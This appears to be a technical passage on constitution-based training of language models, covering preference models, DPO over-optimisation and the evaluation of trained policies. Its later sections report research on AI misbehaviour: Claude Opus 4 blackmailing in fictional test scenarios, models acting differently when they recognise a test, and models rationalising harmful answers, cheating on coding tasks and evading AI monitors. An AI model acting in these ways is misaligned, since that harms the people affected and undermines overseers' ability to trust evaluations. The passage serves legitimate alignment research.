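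An early experiment showed why models needed training to write useful principles. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was 76.1 per cent accurate without principles and 75.9 per cent accurate with principles it wrote itself. When the researchers kept only the principles that had led to correct scores, its accuracy rose to 77.8 per cent. The untrained Gemma model was 59.1 per cent accurate without principles, 64.0 per cent with its own principles and 68.0 per cent with the filtered ones.

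In the first of two training stages, a model wrote several judgements for each item in a set of labelled responses. The researchers discarded judgements that did not match the label, along with items the model always got right, and fine-tuned on the rest. For some items they told the model the best response in advance, but it then sometimes took shortcuts in its critiques.

The second stage used GRPO, with the preference model itself as the policy. When there were several responses, a judgement received a reward of 1 if it scored the labelled best response highest, and −1 otherwise. A strong KL penalty kept the output in the right format and helped prevent severe biases.

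Using extra computation to take several samples improves this kind of model because each sample can contain different principles. The program adds up the samples' scores, which also gives finer distinctions than a single score out of ten. A second model, trained to recognise correct judgements, can discard the worse half of the samples before the scores are added. The table shows average scores on four sets of reward model benchmarks.

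| Method | Samples | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry model on the same base and compatible data | 1 | 68.6 |
| Reasoning preference model | 1 | 67.9 |
| Reasoning preference model | 8 | 70.6 |
| Reasoning preference model | 32 | 71.0 |
| Reasoning preference model with filtering | 8 | 72.0 |
| Reasoning preference model with filtering | 32 | 72.8 |

With random sampling switched off, the reasoning model scored 69.9 from a single judgement, slightly better than the Bradley–Terry model. Going from 8 samples to 32 quadrupled the computation and raised the score by less than a point. On problems with checkable answers, the Bradley–Terry model scored 66.7, against 63.2 for the best version of the reasoning model. The most accurate setup still includes a separate preference model, because the filter is one and outputs a single number.

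For someone training on a constitution, the source of the principles matters more than these differences. The DeepSeek model writes its own principles, and training rewards the ones that predict the labels. A developer could take the labels from a judge that applies the constitution, but the model might then reach the judge's verdicts through principles that aren't in the constitution. Including the constitution in the prompt would give the model the intended principles, but it would make the input longer for every score.

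Liu and colleagues left the use of their model in reinforcement learning to future work. In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy judges its own responses, and reinforcement learning trains its judging and its writing together. DeepSeek reports that this gives robust scores and needs only a small, diverse set of human annotations. But the judge changes throughout the run, so testing it once beforehand is not enough, and a rising score could mean better responses or a more lenient judge. Scoring the same responses with frozen copies of earlier versions would help a developer tell which.

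### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons without any scoring model or reinforcement learning. It starts from the formula given earlier for the KL-regularised optimum, r(y) = β ln(π(y)/ref(y)) + β ln Z, where π is the policy that would be optimal for the scores r. Subtracting one response's score from another's removes the β ln Z term:

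r(A) − r(B) = β ln(π(A)/ref(A)) − β ln(π(B)/ref(B))

The Bradley–Terry model needs only this gap. If A is the preferred response, the DPO loss is

loss = −ln[1 / (1 + e^(−gap))]

This is the loss used to fit a preference model, but the scores now come from the policy's probabilities. Lowering the loss makes A more probable relative to B than it was under the reference policy. The full cross-entropy loss handles soft labels as before.

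As an illustration, suppose the starting policy gives the explained refusal A a probability of 0.40, the one-sentence refusal B 0.50 and everything else 0.10, and the judge's label for A over B is 0.61. At β = 1, the loss is lowest when A is 1.25 times as probable as B. Probabilities of 0.50 for A and 0.40 for B give this ratio, but so do 0.05 and 0.04, with the remaining 0.91 going to responses the judge never evaluated. The loss for this pair does not restrict where that probability goes, although in practice other comparisons and the limits of the model do.

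DPO can therefore over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven values of β, which sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. GPT-4 then compared the results with reference summaries. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the reference model. With weak penalties, the largest models often did best after only a quarter of one pass through the data, while the smallest over-optimised almost immediately. IPO was the least prone to over-optimisation.

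The curve that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fit these win rates well, although a quadratic in the square root of the KL divergence fit about equally well. The similarity is surprising because DPO never uses a faulty preference model to score new responses. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that the comparisons don't fully determine the policy.

They also found that the usual training measurements were little help in choosing a checkpoint. For DPO and SLiC, the policy's accuracy at ranking held-out comparisons by its implied scores had almost no correlation with its win rate, so a developer still has to compare the checkpoints' responses directly.

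### The 2022 method on Llama 3-8B

In *Constitution or Collapse?*, Zhang (2025) repeated the 2022 procedure with Meta's Llama 3-8B, using DPO in place of a preference model and PPO. The model critiqued and revised its answers to harmful questions, and Zhang fine-tuned it on about 10,000 of the revised conversations. GPT-4o then used Anthropic's principles to choose one response from each pair the fine-tuned model produced, which gave about 5,000 comparisons for training.

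| | Before constitutional training | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that succeeded | 71% | 42% |
| Helpfulness, first turn (out of 10) | 6.84 | 6.63 |
| Helpfulness, second turn (out of 10) | 5.28 | 4.28 |

The model became much less harmful, but its answers to follow-up questions got noticeably worse. It also sometimes repeated polite closings, such as "Have a great day!", over and over. Zhang traced the repetition to the supervised stage, where many of the revised answers contained strings of repeated emojis.

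Zhang concludes that small models may be too weak for this kind of self-improvement, but the experiment had no larger model for comparison. It also didn't include a version trained with a preference model, so it is unclear whether DPO made the repetition worse. A developer can avoid part of the problem by searching the revised answers for repeated text before training on them.

*Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, a later course project by Zhang, tried this remedy. GPT-4o-mini removed repeated sentences, emojis and unfinished endings from both the revised answers and the response pairs, and was instructed not to change whether a response refused or complied. Training on 9,844 cleaned pairs went smoothly. The policy's implied scores favoured the chosen response in 67.6 per cent of pairs by the end, up from 31.6 per cent early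 in the run, and the variety of its output fell only slightly.

Zhang takes these curves as evidence that cleaning prevented the collapse, but had not yet tested the finished model for helpfulness, harmlessness and repetition. The curves are weak evidence, because implied accuracy predicted quality poorly for Rafailov and colleagues. Zhang also notes that the curves match the healthy part of those from the original run, which ended with a model that repeated itself.

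### Choosing between the options

The same comparisons can train a Bradley–Terry model, a reasoning preference model or a DPO policy, so a developer can try more than one method. DPO is the cheapest to try first and gives a baseline that a full reinforcement learning run should beat. A separate preference model makes most sense for a long run with an expensive judge. Using the judge directly makes more sense when the run is small, the judge is cheap, or the relevant principles change from one request to the next.

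| Option | Cost | Exploitability | Inspectability | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate preference model | Judge labels each pair once; scoring is then cheap | High once the policy leaves the range of the comparisons | Testable before the run, but gives no reasons | The 2022 results and the largest body of work on over-optimisation |
| Judge as the reward | At least one judge call per response, more with many criteria | No staleness, but the policy can exploit the judge's errors directly | Readable criteria and, if the judge reasons, explanations | 60% preference on summaries for Lee and colleagues; promising results with rubrics, mixed with other changes |
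| Reasoning preference model | Written reasoning for every score, multiplied by the number of samples | Little published evidence under reinforcement learning | Readable principles and critiques, which may differ from the constitution | Better benchmark scores for Liu and colleagues; adopted in DeepSeek-V4 |
| DPO | Lowest, with no sampling or scoring during training | Over-optimises, sometimes within a quarter of one pass | Implied scores are available but predict quality poorly | Rise and fall measured by Rafailov and colleagues; one small replication of the 2022 method by Zhang |

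## Testing the trained model

A developer can't use the preference model or the judge to determine whether the finished policy behaves well. The preference model's score rises in bad runs as well as good ones, and the judge would repeat any systematic mistakes from its labels in the final test.

A judge that helped choose the checkpoint is also poorly suited to the final test. When a developer picks the best of ten checkpoints by one judge's verdicts, the winner's score is partly due to luck with that judge and those prompts. The final test therefore needs new prompts and, if possible, a different judge.

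### Designing the tests

In the most direct test, human raters compare two responses to the same prompt, one from the trained policy and one from the starting policy. The responses appear in random order, and the raters don't know which model wrote which. Helpfulness and harmlessness should be tested on separate prompts and reported separately, because an average can hide a loss in one of them.

A language model can judge far more responses than people can, but it should come from a different model family and have had no part in the training. It should also check one principle at a time. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Judge Models to be Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* that judges are more lenient about a rule when it is part of a longer list. One response in their tests called melatonin generally safe for a ten-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks, without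 mentioning seeing a doctor. Claude Haiku 5.5 judged that this response broke a rule against regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation when it was given OpenAI's whole Model Spec, which contains the same rule. The inconsistency grew with the number of rules for every model tested, and prompting the judge to reason in a structured way did not reliably reduce it. A developer who puts an eighty-page constitution into the judge's prompt may therefore pass responses that break individual principles.

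The tests should also include harmless requests, to measure how often the policy refuses them. Some should be ordinary, and others should resemble dangerous ones, such as asking how to get back into one's own router after forgetting the password. Leading models now refuse so few ordinary requests that measuring the rate takes a large sample. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude Opus 4.6*, gives that model's refusal rate as 0.04 per cent on harmless requests with rich context. At that rate, a thousand requests would most likely produce no refusals. If the policy refuses none of 500 requests, the result shows only that its true refusal rate is probably below 0.6 per cent.

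Fixed sets of prompts miss rare failures, because a deployed model receives far more requests than any test contains. Automated searches for prompts that break a model tend to find very specific attacks that users are unlikely to send in that form. Anthropic describes a method called abstractive red-teaming, which instead searches for whole categories of request where many of the model's responses violate a principle. For the wifi request, such a category might be requests from people who say an elderly neighbour asked them to fix the connection.

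A policy may also recognise that it is being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which some models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which surprised the researchers. Models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. A test can therefore rank two policies correctly and still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour for both. OpenAI combines fixed tests with observation of real use and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour.

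### The 2022 results

Bai and colleagues relied mainly on human judgments to test their models. A crowdworker wrote the user's side of a conversation, two models answered at each turn, and the worker chose the better response. The workers' messages resembled the training prompts but were new. The team collected 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model snapshots, the largest with 52 billion parameters. If every comparison involved two of these snapshots, each snapshot appeared in about 680 harmlessness comparisons on average.

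The team converted the choices into Elo scores, a scale from chess on which only differences matter. A model that is *d* points ahead of another should win this share of comparisons:

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64 per cent of the time.

The constitutional policies were significantly more harmless than the supervised model they started from and the policies trained entirely on human feedback. They were also more harmless than the human-feedback policies at a given level of helpfulness. This advantage over human feedback appeared only after reinforcement learning against the preference model. The supervised model was more harmless than the human-feedback policy trained only for helpfulness, but less harmless than the one trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and it was less helpful than either.

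These results are dated. The models were far weaker than current ones, and the test conversations covered the kinds of request they had been trained on.

### How the raters' instructions affected the comparison

The human-feedback policy trained for both qualities was also at a disadvantage. Its harmlessness labels came from workers who simply chose the more harmless response, which probably favoured evasive answers, but the raters in 2022 were told to mark evasiveness down. The workers had changed too, from people recruited mostly through Upwork and MTurk to people from Surge AI.

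The instruction given to raters can change the Elo gap between two policies even when neither becomes more or less harmful. Suppose the human-feedback policy answers 40 per cent of harmful requests with a curt refusal, as response B does for the wifi request, while the constitutional policy explains its refusal. On the other 60 per cent, the two policies are equally good. Raters who consider only harm have no reason to prefer either refusal, so each policy wins half the comparisons and the gap is zero. Under the new instruction, the constitutional policy wins all of the 40 per cent and half of the rest, or 70 per cent overall, which gives it a lead of 147 Elo points.

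This probably explains part of the 2022 gap. The human-feedback policy's harmlessness score fell late in training, and Bai and colleagues suspect that the policy was becoming more evasive and raters were penalizing it for that.

A second measurement supports their explanation. In separate red-teaming conversations, crowdworkers had rated from 0 to 4 how successfully they got a model to say something harmful. The team fine-tuned a language model to predict these ratings, then used it to score 256 responses to each of 64 hand-picked, held-out prompts. By this absolute measure, the same human-feedback policy and both constitutional policies became less harmful during training, while the policy trained only for helpfulness became more harmful. Absolute scores don't penalise evasiveness as the comparisons did, which would explain why the two measures moved in opposite directions. The team warns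 that the absolute scores may be poorly calibrated, because workers used the scale differently. The scorer was also a learned model, though it was trained on people's ratings, not the training judge's labels.

The results show that the constitutional policies came closer to what the team wanted in 2022, which was a harmless assistant that explains itself. After reading samples, Bai and colleagues described the policies as "virtually never evasive". The results don't show that AI labels are better than human ones, because the two sets of labels followed different instructions. To test that, a developer would give people and the AI judge the same principles and pairs, train one preference model on each set of labels, and keep everything else the same.

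### Google's comparison of human and AI feedback

Lee and colleagues came closer to such an experiment in 2024. They fitted one reward model to human labels and another to AI labels, trained a policy against each, and asked people to evaluate the responses. Evaluators ranked the responses for summaries and helpfulness. For harmlessness, they rated each response separately as harmless or harmful, because many were equally safe and therefore hard to rank.

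| | AI feedback | Human feedback | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 71% | 73% | – |
| Helpful responses preferred to the starting model's | 63% | 64% | – |
| Responses rated harmless | 88% | 76% | 64% |

In direct comparisons, evaluators preferred the AI-feedback policy's summaries 50 per cent of the time and its helpful responses 52 per cent of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. The 12-point lead on harmlessness was statistically significant.

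The human harmlessness labels came from Anthropic's earlier human-feedback dataset, so they share some history with the labels behind the 2022 comparison. But noise in the human labels is a more likely explanation for this result than evasiveness. The AI judge matched only about 72 per cent of them, yet its labels produced the policy that other people rated as safer. Evasiveness can't explain the result because a curt refusal counts as harmless, so labels that favoured curt refusals should have raised the human-feedback policy's rate of harmless responses.

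A policy that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100 per cent, so readers need a helpfulness score for the same policy to interpret the 88 per cent.

Every policy in the experiment also started from the smallest PaLM 2 model, while the largest supplied the AI labels, so some of the benefit may have come from the stronger model's knowledge. Training on either kind of feedback made responses longer, which may have swayed the evaluators, but both policies still beat the starting model after a correction for length. In the summaries, the researchers noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented details and the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote less fluently. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small would reveal only a large difference.

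This comparison is also old, but it is still the usual evidence on the question. In their April 2026 survey, Liu and colleagues cite it for the claim that AI feedback can match human feedback on summaries and dialogue. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) cites a less favourable finding by Li and others (2024), that basic AI feedback made a model more harmless but sometimes less correct. Li and others proposed mixing human and AI feedback to fix this. Lee and colleagues had tried one such mixture and found it no better than human feedback alone, although they thought other mixtures might work. A developer who already has human labels can find out which kind of feedback works better for a particular project by training a small policy on each.

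### Situations unlike the training prompts

Neither experiment tested the policies far from their training prompts. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey is describing alignment training in general, not training with a preference model specifically.

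Most of the alignment data for the Claude 4 models was RLHF data from ordinary chat, without software tools. This had been enough for models that people mainly talked to, but Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of tests using fictional scenarios. They concluded that the training had failed to cover such situations rather than encouraged blackmail, and that the model had therefore fallen back on what it learned in pretraining.

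Their attempts to fix the problem show why a test has to differ from the training data. They first fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptations similar to those in the test, which lowered its average rate of misaligned behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. Using responses that also reasoned about the model's values lowered it to 3 per cent. But training on scenarios like the test did not improve the results of a broader automated audit. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on these scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone. It still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which the blackmail test alone would not have shown.

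In the most efficient dataset, which was very different from the test, a user faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice in line with the constitution. About 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as roughly 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, and the resulting model also did best on the broader audit. This training was supervised, with no reward from a preference model. Kutasov and colleagues also found that adding unused tools and more varied instructions to ordinary harmlessness prompts made reinforcement learning reduce misbehaviour faster.

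In *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026), Li, Wichers and colleagues studied how explanations affect what a model learns from examples. Before fine-tuning, they trained models on synthetic documents about the principles the models were meant to follow. In an experiment described in The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, two models learned the same cheese preferences. One had first been trained on documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other on documents that attributed them to affordability. The first model then took more pro-American positions on policy, while the second came to prefer accessible products in areas such as art and fashion. In a safety test, the method cut the misalignment rate of Qwen3-32B from 54 to 7 per cent. The method did not use a preference model, and the researchers did not test whether its effect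 survives reinforcement learning.

For a policy trained on chats like the wifi request, a suitable test might give it network tools as an agent and ask it to get a printer online. The only working connection belongs to a neighbour who never changed the default password. Nobody asks the policy to break in, so it can't pass by recognising such a request.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against failures such as deception. They then tested the best methods on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits lasting several turns, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Their work did not involve a constitution, but the same checks are worth applying to a policy trained on one.

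### Behaviour after further training

Developers often continue training after this stage, for example to improve a model's coding, and new rewards can undo what the model learned from the constitution. Kutasov and colleagues tested this on four versions of a small Claude model, three of which had been trained on documents about the constitution. They gave all four the same reinforcement learning for harmlessness, and the versions that started out better aligned stayed better aligned throughout. The researchers do not say whether a preference model supplied the reward. Because the reward favoured harmlessness, this was an easy test of whether the alignment would last.

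Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, ran a much harder test. They trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on constitutions with five rules, including rules against causing harm and gaming evaluations. They used synthetic documents, then example answers, then reinforcement learning in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored each answer directly, without a preference model. Afterwards they rewarded the models for breaking the rules.

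In one experiment, researchers rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. Within 60 training steps, the original gpt-oss-20b's rate of harmful answers to new requests of this kind rose from 8 to 82 per cent. The constitution-trained models had reached 60 per cent by then, and by step 120 they were about as harmful as the original. When the researchers also kept rewarding models for following the constitution on other prompts during the same run, the rate at step 120 was still 65 per cent. A model trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

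The constitution-trained models retained their rules. In 92 per cent of their harmful answers, the reasoning beforehand included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". A developer can look for these arguments in a policy's written reasoning as an early sign that a new reward is working against the constitution.

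The second experiment rewarded cheating on coding tasks, and the constitution-trained models learned to cheat there too. Adding questions about the constitution to about a quarter of each training step did not help, perhaps because those questions were single exchanges while the coding tasks took many steps. On one of the two coding benchmarks, AI monitors caught fewer cheats by these models than by the original model. Some effects of the constitution training lasted outside the rewarded behaviour. On short writing tasks, the constitution-trained models cheated only about half as often as the original model after the same training.

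Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or none, and found little difference. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's results on explanations. However, the constitution with the fullest reasons justified avoiding harm by America's need to keep its lead in AI, which is a strange basis for such a rule. The experiment also used a single model with 20 billion parameters, trained once on each constitution, and the rewards for misbehaviour were deliberately artificial. None of the models had been trained against a preference model, so we don't know whether the 2022 procedure would do better or worse.

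Until someone tests that, a developer has to repeat the tests after every training stage that follows the one that used the constitution. If the next stage rewards passing software tests, the developer should keep the original harmful and harmless requests and add coding tasks that the policy could pass by cheating.
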